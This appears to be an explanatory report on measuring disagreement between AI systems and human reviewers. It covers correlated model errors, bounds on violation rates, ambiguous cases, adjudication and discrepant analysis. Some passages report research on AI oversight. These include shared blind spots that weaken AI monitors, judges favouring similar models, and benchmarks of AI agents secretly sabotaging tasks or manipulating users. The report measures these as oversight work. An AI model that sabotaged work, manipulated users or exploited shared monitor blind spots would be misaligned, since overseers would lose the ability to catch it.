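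The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.33 in the example at the start of this section, where the AI and the reviewer are both wrong on 2 per cent of cases. By the formula the previous section used for repeated answers from one model, nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6.

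If the nine models on the panel had erred independently, their majority would have been right on about 94 per cent of items. It was right on 72 per cent, almost exactly the same as the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

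The difficulty of the items explained little of the shortfall. Kohli recalculated the prediction with separate error rates for items on which people agreed a lot, somewhat or little, and this explained only 7 per cent of it. Using ten levels of difficulty instead of three explained 13.5 per cent. Combining the votes with the Dawid–Skene algorithm or weighting them by accuracy recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

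Some of these shared errors may be defensible minority answers, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divided people. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although the human majority chose that label for only 16.5 per cent of items. The models may apply that label more loosely than people do. But nine models that share an interpretation still don't provide nine separate opinions. The panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

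The overlap may grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. More accurate models agree more often simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure of similarity that removes this effect. It has the same form as kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

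Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with the similar mistakes having a common source in that stage of training.

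More accurate models can be more similar and still share fewer errors in total. Two models that are 70 per cent accurate on yes/no questions, with a similarity of 0.2, are both wrong on 13 per cent of them. At 90 per cent accuracy and a similarity of 0.5, they are both wrong on only 5.5 per cent. But the share of each model's errors that the other repeats rises from 44 to 55 per cent, so a second model catches a smaller proportion of the errors that remain. The models in this study are well behind those now in use, so the study can't establish how far the trend has continued.

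Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for the marked model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41).

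A less accurate overseer can still be useful if its mistakes differ from the AI's, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing one. Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had learned the task. The larger models improved most on tasks where their mistakes overlapped least with the smaller models'. This held, though less strongly, after they accounted for the difference in accuracy.

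### What can be known without assuming independence

Chen and colleagues prove that without any limits on how raters' errors are related, the raters' answers alone are consistent with any prevalence of violations from 0 to 100 per cent, because the answers could be entirely unrelated to the truth. Adding raters does not change this, and neither does assuming that raters flag violations at least as often as harmless messages, because the two rates could still be equal.

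Outside information about accuracy does narrow the range. Suppose a rater flags a share p of all messages, and a check against known answers has shown that the rater's sensitivity is at least Se and specificity at least Sp. The rater flags at least Se of the violations, so violations cannot make up more than p/Se of the messages. By the same reasoning, harmless messages cannot make up more than (1 − p)/Sp. The prevalence π must therefore satisfy:

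(p + Sp − 1)/Sp ≤ π ≤ p/Se

Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 texts that experts had labelled as toxic or not, with GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 as raters. GPT-4 flagged 56.2 per cent of the texts, with a sensitivity of 79.5 per cent and a specificity of 87.1 per cent. The formula gives a prevalence between 49.7 and 70.7 per cent, and the true figure was 65.0 per cent. When the researchers replaced the measured accuracies with cautious lower limits to allow for sampling error, the range widened to 46.8 to 74.4 per cent.

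The range is wide because the formula treats the accuracies as minimums. If the forum knew both accuracies exactly, it could solve for the prevalence and get 65 per cent. But that would require the rater to perform exactly as well on the forum's messages as it did in the check, which is a much stronger assumption than performing at least as well.

The two weaker models did not narrow the range. All three models missed the same 14.2 per cent of the toxic texts, compared with the 4.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Without a record of which models flagged each text, the range would have been wider, at 34.8 to 73.1 per cent, because a flag from GPT-4 would have counted the same as one from the much less sensitive Claude-2.

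Similar limits apply to disagreements. If a forum knows from outside checks that its AI is 97 per cent accurate and its reviewer 90 per cent, both can be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 3 per cent of yes/no cases, so the AI is at fault in 0 to 23 per cent of disagreements. The forum can work out the exact share from the disagreement rate in its log. If that rate is 9 per cent, both must be wrong on 2 per cent of cases, and the AI is at fault in about 11 per cent of disagreements. If the forum knows only that the reviewer is at least 90 per cent accurate, the same disagreement rate guarantees only that the AI is at least 81 per cent accurate.

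## How can an ambiguous case be told from a mistake?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that every case has one correct answer. If the forum's rule permits two answers to a message, the AI and the reviewer can disagree without either being wrong.

The AI flagged the comment "Only an idiot would wire it like that", and the reviewer allowed it. The forum could try four tests to tell whether the case is ambiguous or a mistake, but each can mislead.

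| Test | Result that suggests a mistake | Result that suggests several defensible answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask other competent people | They all give the same answer | They split | A hard case with one correct answer also splits people |
| Ask the same person again later | The answer changes | The answer stays the same | A lasting misunderstanding also stays the same |
| Check the reasons | One reason rests on a misreading | Both reasons hold up | Some judges accept almost any reason |
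| Clarify the rule | People still disagree | They now agree | The new rule may miss the point of the old one |

### Splits among competent people

Nakamura and colleagues tried the first test on texts from 14 political science studies. Thirteen of the studies came from three leading journals. The fourteenth, on whether speeches at the United Nations treat climate change as a security threat, was a deliberately hard case. For each study, the researchers chose one yes/no question, drew 100 texts at random and wrote a codebook (a set of labelling instructions) based on the published article. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, labelled every text without discussing it. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, followed the same codebooks, and 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each.

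Agreement among the three coders, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for spotting attacks on an opponent in campaign messages to −0.02 for spotting emotive language in parliamentary speeches. The researchers set aside one coder at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the seven more reliable tasks, the models matched the third coder on about 89 per cent of texts where the other two agreed, but on only 66 per cent where they split. In the seven less reliable tasks, the figures were 81 and 65 per cent. The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that divided the coders. In the more reliable tasks, the chance that two randomly drawn model answers differed was 7.5 per cent where the coders agreed and 25 per cent where they split.

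If all these disagreements came from careless mistakes spread evenly across the texts, a split between two coders would barely affect how often a model matched the third. It does affect it, so something about the texts must contribute to the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the texts or the codebooks.

Shared difficulty could produce almost exactly the same pattern without any ambiguity. Suppose every text has one correct answer. Three quarters of the texts are easy, and each coder and model gets 98 per cent of them right. The rest are hard, and each gets 70 per cent right, with independent errors within each group. A model would then match the third coder on 90 per cent of texts where the other two agree and 66 per cent where they split. The three coders would not be unanimous on 20 per cent of texts, compared with 19 per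 cent in the seven more reliable tasks.

Specialists can help separate the two explanations, because they should find a text easier if it is hard only for readers who lack knowledge. The researchers recruited five specialists for two of the tasks. The specialists agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60 per cent of the time on texts where the models were most divided, as often as the three coders did. This makes ambiguity more plausible, although the comparison covered only 40 texts and some questions are hard even for specialists.

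The crowd workers' answers look more like mistakes. On the texts where specialists almost always agreed, crowd workers agreed with the specialists only 68 per cent of the time and with each other only 60 per cent. A lone dissent on a text like this is good evidence of an error, as it is with the clear-cut chest X-rays.

The three coders had no training on the tasks and no practice round. A trained team would probably have agreed more often, so some of the apparent ambiguity may just be inexperience. However, the pattern was similar in three further studies with detailed codebooks written by other researchers. In one of them, the six original coders sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, and their average alpha was only 0.45 despite the detailed codebook.

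### Repeated answers

A momentary lapse will usually disappear on a second look. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeated labels to estimate how often people depart from the answer they would usually give. Suppose a rater does so with probability p each time they see a yes/no question. Two answers to the same question differ if exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction r is 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives:

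p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The researchers applied this to 1.8 million online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeated labels. In one group of closely contested comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, so p was about 0.18.

The forum can use p to estimate how a panel would split without lapses. If a share s of the labels are "toxic", the share of raters who usually answer "toxic" is (s − p)/(1 − 2p). For a comment with 60 per cent "toxic" labels, this is about 65 per cent. Lapses made the panel look slightly more evenly divided than it was, but about a third of the raters do hold a stable minority view.

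Holding that view consistently does not make it defensible, and an AI's consistency can be even less informative. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times on each text. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41 per cent of the texts that divided the coders and 11 per cent of those that didn't. Gemma 3 27B did so on only 2 per cent of the texts that divided the coders and 1 per cent of the rest, so it was almost as consistent on contested texts as on clear ones.

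A changed answer isn't always a mistake, either. Gordon and colleagues point out that a fact checker who rereads an article may notice a different part of it and reach a different verdict, and might accept either one. The repeat test is therefore most useful for catching carelessness on cases that other people find clear.

### Reasons for each answer

Asking the AI for its reasons can reveal a misreading that it makes every time, which repeating the question would miss. Suppose the AI flagged the radio comment as an insult to another member, but the radio belonged to the writer. Then the AI's reason is false. If the radio belonged to someone else, the AI might argue that the comment calls that person an idiot, and the reviewer might argue that it only criticises the wiring, without either argument depending on a factual mistake.

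Chew and colleagues studied reasons using the VariErr dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, four people judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained their answer. Two months later, they judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written each one.

Chew and colleagues compared two definitions of error: departing from the consensus, and later rejecting one's own answer and explanation. On ambiguous pairs, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher, but the odds of rejecting one's own answer were about a third lower. People whom a majority vote would mark wrong therefore usually stood by what they had written. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to decide which pairs were ambiguous. Standing by one's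 own reason is also weak evidence of being right, since a person can make the same bad argument twice.

Whether other people accepted a reason depended heavily on who was judging it. A judge one standard deviation more lenient than average had nearly three times the odds of accepting a given reason, but it made almost no difference who had written it. If a forum asks one reviewer to check the AI's reasons, the result may mostly reflect how strict that reviewer is.

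Chew and colleagues also propose using such variation to decide whether a task has one shared truth. If some items are hard for everyone and raters otherwise behave alike, a single truth is plausible. If acceptance depends on the judge, or on which two people are involved, each person may have their own stable interpretation. They conclude this task is closer to the second kind. But the items mattered almost as much as the judges, and there were only four judges. The researchers add that two people might consistently accept each other's reasons because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences.

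Comparing the reasons AI models give for their verdicts may add little to comparing the verdicts themselves. In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, Wawer and Chudziak gave 600 social media posts to five copies of one model, each told to emphasise a different value, such as preventing harm or free expression. They expected people to disagree most about posts where the copies reasoned alike but reached different verdicts. Human ratings varied about twice as much when the copies' verdicts split (a standard deviation of 0.77 against 0.40). Among split verdicts, however, the similarity of the reasoning made no significant difference. The researchers measured only how similar the explanations were as text, so their result doesn't show whether checking the soundness of the reasons would help.

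### Clearer rules

If a rule is ambiguous, collecting more labels may not help, because labels show how the labeller read the rule and not which reading its author intended. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to mark comments as toxic or safe, with no mention of sarcasm. "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do.

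Suppose the two readings give different answers on 20 per cent of messages. Any answer an AI gives on one of these messages is wrong under one of the readings. Its error rates under the two readings therefore add up to at least 20 per cent, so at least one is 10 per cent or more. More labels from the same source would not change this, but the rule's author could by clarifying which reading was meant. Anahtarci also tried to measure ambiguity from a small model's probabilities, but rewording the prompt reduced the guaranteed minimum to zero. That method therefore can't establish how ambiguous a rule is to people.

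Nakamura and colleagues tried to clarify the codebook for one of their less reliable tasks, judging whether advice to American leaders in Cold War crises was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. With the revised codebook, agreement among the three coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, but two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. As printed, the two codebooks have nearly identical definitions and rules, and the main addition is four worked examples. Examples may therefore improve agreement more than definitions do. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving people a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

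The coders may have improved partly because they were labelling the same texts for the second time and one of them had written the new codebook. The crowd workers provide a better test of the revision, because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or the new version. Two workers' answers to the same text differed 42 per cent of the time with the old version and 29 per cent with the new. Their agreement with the three coders was only slightly higher with the new version, at 66 per cent compared with 60, and that difference could be due to chance. The revision clearly made the workers more consistent with each other, but it may not have brought them closer to the coders' interpretation.

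Even a large improvement doesn't prove that the old rule was ambiguous, because worked examples also help people who had misunderstood a clear rule. The forum could ask the people who wrote the rule whether the original wording settled the radio comment. If it did, one side had made a mistake. If they had to make a new decision, neither side was wrong before then.

The forum could also get reviewers to agree by abandoning the purpose of its rule. If it banned every message containing the word "idiot", reviewers would almost never disagree, but they would remove a member's joke about their own soldering and keep a cruel message that avoids the word. Nakamura and colleagues describe this as a tension between reliability (different people get the same result) and validity (the result captures the intended concept). Their revised codebook seems to have avoided the problem. The coders disagreed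 with the original study's annotators about as often as they disagreed with each other, so they had probably not just settled on an interpretation of their own.

### Counting when some cases stay ambiguous

Some messages will remain ambiguous under any usable rule. Nakamura and colleagues suggest leaving these cases open and calculating the range of results that the defensible answers allow. The lowest possible share of violations counts every ambiguous case as harmless, and the highest counts every one as a violation:

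clear violations / all cases ≤ share of violations ≤ (clear violations + ambiguous cases) / all cases

For example, if 3 of 10 messages are clear violations, 5 are clearly harmless and 2 are ambiguous, the share of violations is between 30 and 50 per cent.

For a large collection, the researchers use disagreement among models as a first guess at which cases are ambiguous, then correct it with a random sample that people have read. Suppose a forum has 1,000 messages. The models disagree about 150 and label 170 of the other 850 as violations. The first estimate is therefore that 17 to 32 per cent of the messages are violations, depending on how many of the 150 are counted.

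Reviewers then read 100 messages chosen at random, so each one represents ten. Among the sampled messages the models disagreed about, the reviewers find 6 that are clear, including 2 violations. Among the rest, they find 3 that are ambiguous, including 1 that the models had labelled a violation. The estimated number of ambiguous messages falls from 150 to 120 (150 − 60 + 30), and the estimated number of clear violations rises from 170 to 180 (170 + 20 − 10). The corrected range is 18 to 30 per cent.

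This calculation assumes that the labels on clear messages are correct, though Nakamura and colleagues also give a version that corrects wrong labels found in the sample. If reviewers overlook ambiguous messages, the range will be too narrow, so the researchers recommend treating a message as ambiguous unless reviewers can rule out every defensible alternative.

Even a modest number of ambiguous cases can change a study's findings. After refining the codebook for the climate speeches, the researchers still judged 24 of 200 passages ambiguous. When they estimated which countries were more likely to present climate change as a security threat, choosing different defensible labels for such passages could turn a positive association into a negative one.

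The forum can treat its disagreements the same way. Suppose the AI and the reviewer disagree on 120 of the 1,000 messages, and 70 of these are ambiguous. Only the other 50 contain a mistake, so the methods in earlier sections for estimating who made it apply only to them.

### Disagreement that no rule should remove

The forum's owners can allow harsh criticism of someone's work, but they can't decide whether members find it hurtful. If the owners want to know how members feel, a codebook that made everyone give the same answer would destroy the information they were trying to collect.

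People judge offence differently for many reasons. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which feminist activists, anti-racism activists and amateurs labelled hate speech differently. Experience doesn't remove such differences. In another study they cite, moderators of a popular Reddit community disagreed on 29 per cent of removed posts. Chew and colleagues list perspective, experience, background knowledge and values as sources of stable differences.

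Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how well an AI can do when people differ in this way. They compared its answers with each person's estimated usual answer instead of the single majority label used in the standard test. They scored a toxicity model by the chance that it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. The model scored 0.97 on the standard test but 0.73 on theirs. A hypothetical model that always gave the majority answer would also have scored only 0.73 on their test.

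The real model is long out of date, but the limit applies to any system that gives everyone the same answer. If 65 per cent of people consistently find a comment toxic and 35 per cent don't, either answer contradicts at least 35 per cent of them. The limit hardly matters when people agree. When people chose which meaning of a word a sentence used, the majority answer matched their usual answers 99.7 per cent of the time. In a check using comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, the correction for lapses closed only 27 per cent of the gap in accuracy that lapses had caused.

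People may also accept an answer they wouldn't have chosen. The forced-choice format that Guerdan and colleagues examine in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) doesn't record which other answers they would accept.

Suppose two forums each ask 100 members whether a message is offensive, and in both, 60 say yes and 40 say no. Every member of the first forum thinks either answer is reasonable, while every member of the second thinks only their own answer is. If an AI answers "no", everyone on the first forum accepts its answer, but 60 members of the second reject it. Because the yes/no totals are identical, the forums can distinguish the two situations only by asking members to mark every answer they find reasonable. The method of Gordon and colleagues would not detect the difference either, because it counts only the answer each person would usually choose,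 not others they would accept.

### What "the AI is wrong" can still mean

An answer key can be a poor standard where people legitimately differ. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to answer questions from nine published tests of social, moral and other everyday reasoning. On average, people matched the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time. One test labels the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. An AI that called the sentence supportive would be marked wrong even though it agreed with most people.

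Ying and colleagues argue that for subjective judgements, researchers should compare an AI with the whole range of human answers. By that standard, an AI can be clearly wrong about a matter of taste even though no person's reaction is wrong. For example, if it predicts that 5 per cent of the forum's members will find a message offensive and 40 per cent do, its prediction is wrong.

An AI can also be wrong about the facts behind a judgement, for instance by attributing an insult to the wrong member. It can give an answer that no competent person finds reasonable, such as calling a plain request for a circuit diagram abusive. An AI that filters messages for one member is wrong when it hides messages that the member would, on reflection, want to see, whatever the majority thinks.

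An AI can also be wrong by being inconsistent, even when a case has no single correct answer. Suppose the AI removes the comment "Only an idiot would wire it like that" when a new member posts it, but allows it from a long-standing member in the same circumstances. Either decision might be defensible alone, but if the policy doesn't distinguish between new and long-standing members, the AI has misapplied it to at least one of them.

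## Who turns out to be right when disagreements are re-examined?

Several research teams have had someone re-judge cases on which an AI and a person disagreed. This process, called adjudication, works best when the adjudicator took no part in the original disagreement. In a medical study, adjudicators sided with the AI about twice as often as with the person. In two smaller studies, the split was nearly even.

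### Judging disputed cases again

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to an online urgent-care clinic. Patients answered questions in a chat, and an AI used their answers and medical records to suggest a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then spoke to the patient and made the final decision. The AI's and the physician's recommendations matched in 56.8 per cent of visits. Other physicians scored all the mismatches and a sample of the matches, rating each recommendation as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI scored higher in 20.8 per cent of all visits, the treating physician scored higher in 11.3 per cent, and the two scored equally in the rest.

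When the scores differed, the AI's was better 65 per cent of the time. Recommendations differed in 43.2 per cent of visits but scores differed in only 32.1 per cent, so at least a quarter of the differing recommendations received equal scores. In those visits, both choices may have been acceptable.

The adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI, which could have biased them in either direction. The study also covered only visits where the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) discloses that K Health, which developed the AI, funded the work. The AI did well at spotting warning signs, such as urinary infections that might resist antibiotics, while physicians were better at drawing out a fuller history. Some mismatches therefore arose because the AI and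 the physician had different information. Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and nobody knows how many did. The result therefore doesn't show who is right when a physician considers the advice and rejects it.

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, asked which permissions an AI agent needs for an office task, such as permission to read a database or send an external email. A language model labelled 600 invented tasks, and one expert relabelled 60 of them without seeing its answers. They differed on 20 of 688 yes/no decisions. The expert then reviewed these 20 with the model's justifications, and found 10 human errors, 8 model errors and 2 ambiguous cases. The model's error rate was 2.9 per cent when measured against the expert's original labels, and 1.2 per cent after the review. Its penalty score, which gives extra weight to wrongly granted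 high-risk permissions, fell from 15 to 2 because the expert had originally missed several risky permissions that the tasks required.

The expert and the model also rated the sensitivity of each task's data as low, medium or high, and disagreed on 24 of the 60 tasks. This time the expert upheld the human label in 17 cases and the model's in 6. Noyan concludes that the model is less reliable at rating sensitivity. However, the same person wrote the human labels and settled the disputes, and people tend to agree with their own earlier opinions when the categories are vague. The 10 admitted errors on permissions are more convincing because the expert was overturning their own labels, although the model's justifications may have been persuasive even when they were wrong.

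The adjudicator can also be another AI. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, three inexpensive models graded 1,000 proofs, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. This verdict differed from the human grader's on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, regraded 40 of these without seeing any earlier marks. It agreed with the three models on 18 and with the human on 22. Proofs that only the models had passed were overrepresented in the sample (25 of 40, compared with 45 of all 121). Adjusting for this gives an estimate that GPT-5.5 would agree with the models in about 48 per cent of the disputes.

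Many of these disputes came from the marking scale. Human graders could give any mark from 0 to 7, with 6 needed to pass, but the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Human graders had given a 4 or 5 to 32 of the 45 proofs that only the models passed. A model whose assessment matched a human's 5 still had to give a 1 or a 6, and a 6 passed a proof that the human had failed.

### How far to trust the adjudicator

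A nearly even split could mean that the two sides err equally often, but an adjudicator who tossed a coin would produce the same result. More generally, adjudicators' mistakes push the result towards 50 per cent. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of yes/no disputes, and the adjudicator decides correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever side is wrong. The adjudicator will then blame the AI in 26 per cent of disputes (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2).

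An adjudicator who shares one side's blind spots can distort the result much more. Suppose the AI is wrong in 40 of 100 disputes, and the adjudicator catches every error by the human reviewer but repeats half of the AI's errors. The AI will then appear to be right in 80 disputes instead of 60. This is a particular risk when one model adjudicates another's disputes, as GPT-5.5 did, because models share many errors. A human adjudicator from the reviewer's team could have the opposite bias.

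Hiding who gave which answer prevents adjudicators from favouring people or machines as such. It is less clear whether adjudicators should see each side's reasons, which can point to evidence they would have missed but can also be persuasive when wrong. AI adjudicators may be especially easy to mislead. Yeadon and colleagues gave AI markers false solutions to physics questions and found that the markers deferred to them, which made their marks less accurate.

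*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a more careful design for checking two AI judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra. A human adjudicator, who could not see the benchmark's labels, re-examined every case that at least one judge had got wrong according to those labels, along with a sample of cases that both had got right. This sample matters because an adjudicator who knows that every case is disputed may look harder for faults. On the JudgeBench benchmark, the adjudicator sided with GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disagreements and with JEV in only one. Random mistakes by the adjudicator are very unlikely to have produced such a lopsided result.

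Small samples add uncertainty. If the 18 permission disputes with a clear loser were a random sample, the human's true share of the errors could be from about 31 to 78 per cent. For the 40 regraded proofs, the range for the models' share of wins is roughly 30 to 60 per cent. A forum would need to adjudicate about 100 disputes to reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points.

### Tests with known answers

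When a test comes with correct answers, or a later outcome shows whether a forecast came true, researchers can count who was right without an adjudicator. Xu and colleagues compared lay people with GPT-5-mini in this way on several sets of questions. On FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that people could look up online, only the people were right on 12 questions, and only the model was right on more than three times as many. All 12 were simple questions, such as which was the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better on questions that combined several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

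The link between the type of case and who was right was clearest on Hidden Agenda, a set of conversations in which an AI tutor may be trying to manipulate the user. People and the model were almost equally accurate overall, but they were right in different disputes. People caught social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as learning materials. An overseer could have picked the right side almost every time by looking at the kind of threat, but would have done little better than chance by relying on overall accuracy. The researchers noticed this pattern by reading a fairly small number of disputed cases, so it still needs testing on new ones.

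An overseer who is clearly less accurate than the AI can still be right in a substantial share of their disagreements. On SHADE-Arena, which contains records of AI agents that may be secretly sabotaging their work, the model judged 58 per cent of cases correctly and people judged 42 per cent correctly. They disagreed on about 60 per cent of cases, and the identity from the section on probability implies that the model was wrong in about 37 per cent of those disagreements. People tended to notice familiar kinds of fraud, while the model found sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as incorrect allocation amounts.

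Shi and colleagues found that which side is right more often can change even when the disagreement rate doesn't. In one task, lay raters and Sonnet chose the better of two replies by an AI assistant. They disagreed on about 40 per cent of pairs, whether or not the replies were nearly identical. When the replies were nearly identical, the raters were right in 42 disagreements and Sonnet in 25. In the remaining disagreements, the raters were right in 28 and Sonnet in 75.

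Sonnet's 75 to 28 lead is too large to plausibly be chance, but two equally good judges would produce a lead of 42 to 25 about one time in twenty. The raters also led Google's Gemini on near-identical pairs, by 38 to 25, but that comparison reused the same human answers. "Right" here means matching the preference of the person in the original conversation, and the raters didn't see all of its context. A loss therefore shows that a judge failed to predict that person's choice, and the chosen reply may not have been better in any other sense.

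Lessons from disputes with one AI may also not apply to another. When only the raters wanted to refuse a clearly specified instruction to a household robot, they were usually right against Sonnet, but against Gemini they were right in only 20 of 34 cases. Shi and colleagues also tested automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, using 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and judges. Even the best rule for each combination, picked with hindsight, was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than simply using the better source.

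### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key can also be wrong, or be based on a slightly different question from the one people were asked. In the version of SHADE-Arena that Xu and colleagues used, the key counted a record as innocent if the agent completed its official task but not its secret one. The raters, however, had to decide whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. A rater who reasonably called a failed sabotage attempt suspicious would therefore be marked wrong.

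In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) audited the labels of two benchmarks, QAGS-C and SummEval, which test whether a summary contains claims that the original article doesn't support. They gave 1,835 summaries to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the researchers then re-examined 141 cases in which at least one model contradicted the benchmark's label. When both models contradicted it, the two researchers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval.

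The adjudicators' decisions depended heavily on what the models had reported. The table shows the number of cases, across both benchmarks, in which the adjudicators agreed with the model or models that contradicted the label.

| Who contradicted the label | Reported an unsupported claim | Found no unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 29 of 34 | 1 of 23 |
| Both models | 43 of 44 | 27 of 40 |

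A reported error is easy to check because the model quotes the offending words and the adjudicator can look for support in the article. The 43 successful reports are therefore good evidence that the original annotators missed real errors. The 27 summaries that the models successfully defended show a different fault in the labels. SummEval, which supplied 21 of them, labels a summary inaccurate if any of its three experts gave it less than the highest score.

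The adjudicators had no special training for the task, and seeing the models' reasons may have influenced them. They may also have been too ready to find fault, since they decided that 76 per cent of the disputed summaries contained unsupported claims. When they still disagreed after discussion, they took a majority vote that included the two models' original answers, so those answers counted in deciding whether the models had been right. This could have affected only a small minority of cases, because the adjudicators had agreed on at least 83 per cent from the start.

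*On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found nearly the opposite. Three researchers re-examined 127 questions that models had apparently got wrong. By majority vote, they blamed the model for 107 and a bad or ambiguous label for 20. They had deliberately included extra questions with suspect labels, so bad labels probably account for an even smaller share of the full set.

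The two results are compatible because errors in an answer key, like those of a human overseer, account for a larger share of mismatches as the model improves. For example, if 3 per cent of a key's yes/no labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors, the key is wrong in 7 per cent of mismatches with a model that is 70 per cent accurate. With a model that is 97 per cent accurate, the key is wrong in half of them. A key that was accurate enough for testing weak models can therefore be unreliable for identifying the remaining errors of strong ones.

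### Errors hidden in agreements

Correcting the disputed labels after adjudication and then recalculating the AI's accuracy is what medical researchers call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. This method assumes that every agreement is correct, but two tests can agree and both be wrong. Medical researchers have criticised it for decades, and the FDA, which regulates diagnostic tests in the US, gives special attention to its problems in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

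In the forum with 2 per cent shared errors, described in the section on shared errors, only the AI is wrong on 10 out of 1,000 messages, only the reviewer on 80, and both on 20. The AI is therefore wrong on 30 messages, which makes it 97 per cent accurate.

| How the forum scores its AI | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| Treat every answer by the reviewer as correct | 91% |
| Correct the reviewer's answers in the 90 disagreements only | 99% |
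| Correct the answers in all 1,000 cases | 97% |

Correcting only the disagreements can never lower the AI's score, because each disputed case already counts against the AI. Even with a perfect adjudicator, this method overstates both parties' accuracy by the share of cases they both get wrong. Lipman and Astles, in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that this bias usually makes a laboratory test look better than it is.

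Discrepant analysis can still come closer to the truth than treating the reviewer as infallible. In this example it is off by 2 points, while trusting the reviewer is off by 6. For yes/no questions and a perfect adjudicator, discrepant analysis is closer whenever errors made only by the reviewer are more than twice as common as errors the reviewer and the AI share.

The bias can be much larger for sensitivity. Suppose the forum's 1,000 messages include 100 violations, and the 20 shared errors are all violations that both parties missed. The AI missed 5 more on its own, so it caught 75 and its sensitivity is 75 per cent. Discrepant analysis identifies only 80 violations. The AI caught 75 of those, so its sensitivity appears to be 94 per cent.

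The corrected figures of Atasoy and colleagues have the same weakness. Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7 to 96.2 per cent after they corrected the disputed labels, but they left the other 194 labels unchecked. Medical researchers still report results this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results and then reported that agreement on positive cases had improved to 95.3 per cent, although 34 of the discrepancies remained unresolved. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated the discrepancies but left its performance figures unchanged.

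Adding another judge can reveal some hidden errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, selected 834 sections for adjudication, nearly all because of a disagreement. It included 389 of these because GPT-5 had disagreed with at least one human annotator. Most of the 834 sections contained an error, but this rate does not represent the whole dataset because the study chose sections that looked suspicious.

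To measure accuracy without this bias, the FDA requires an adjudicator that reliably establishes the truth, and a check of at least some of the agreements. If the forum checks random samples of both its disagreements and its agreements, it can estimate the AI's accuracy as:

accuracy = 1 − dw − (1 − d)q

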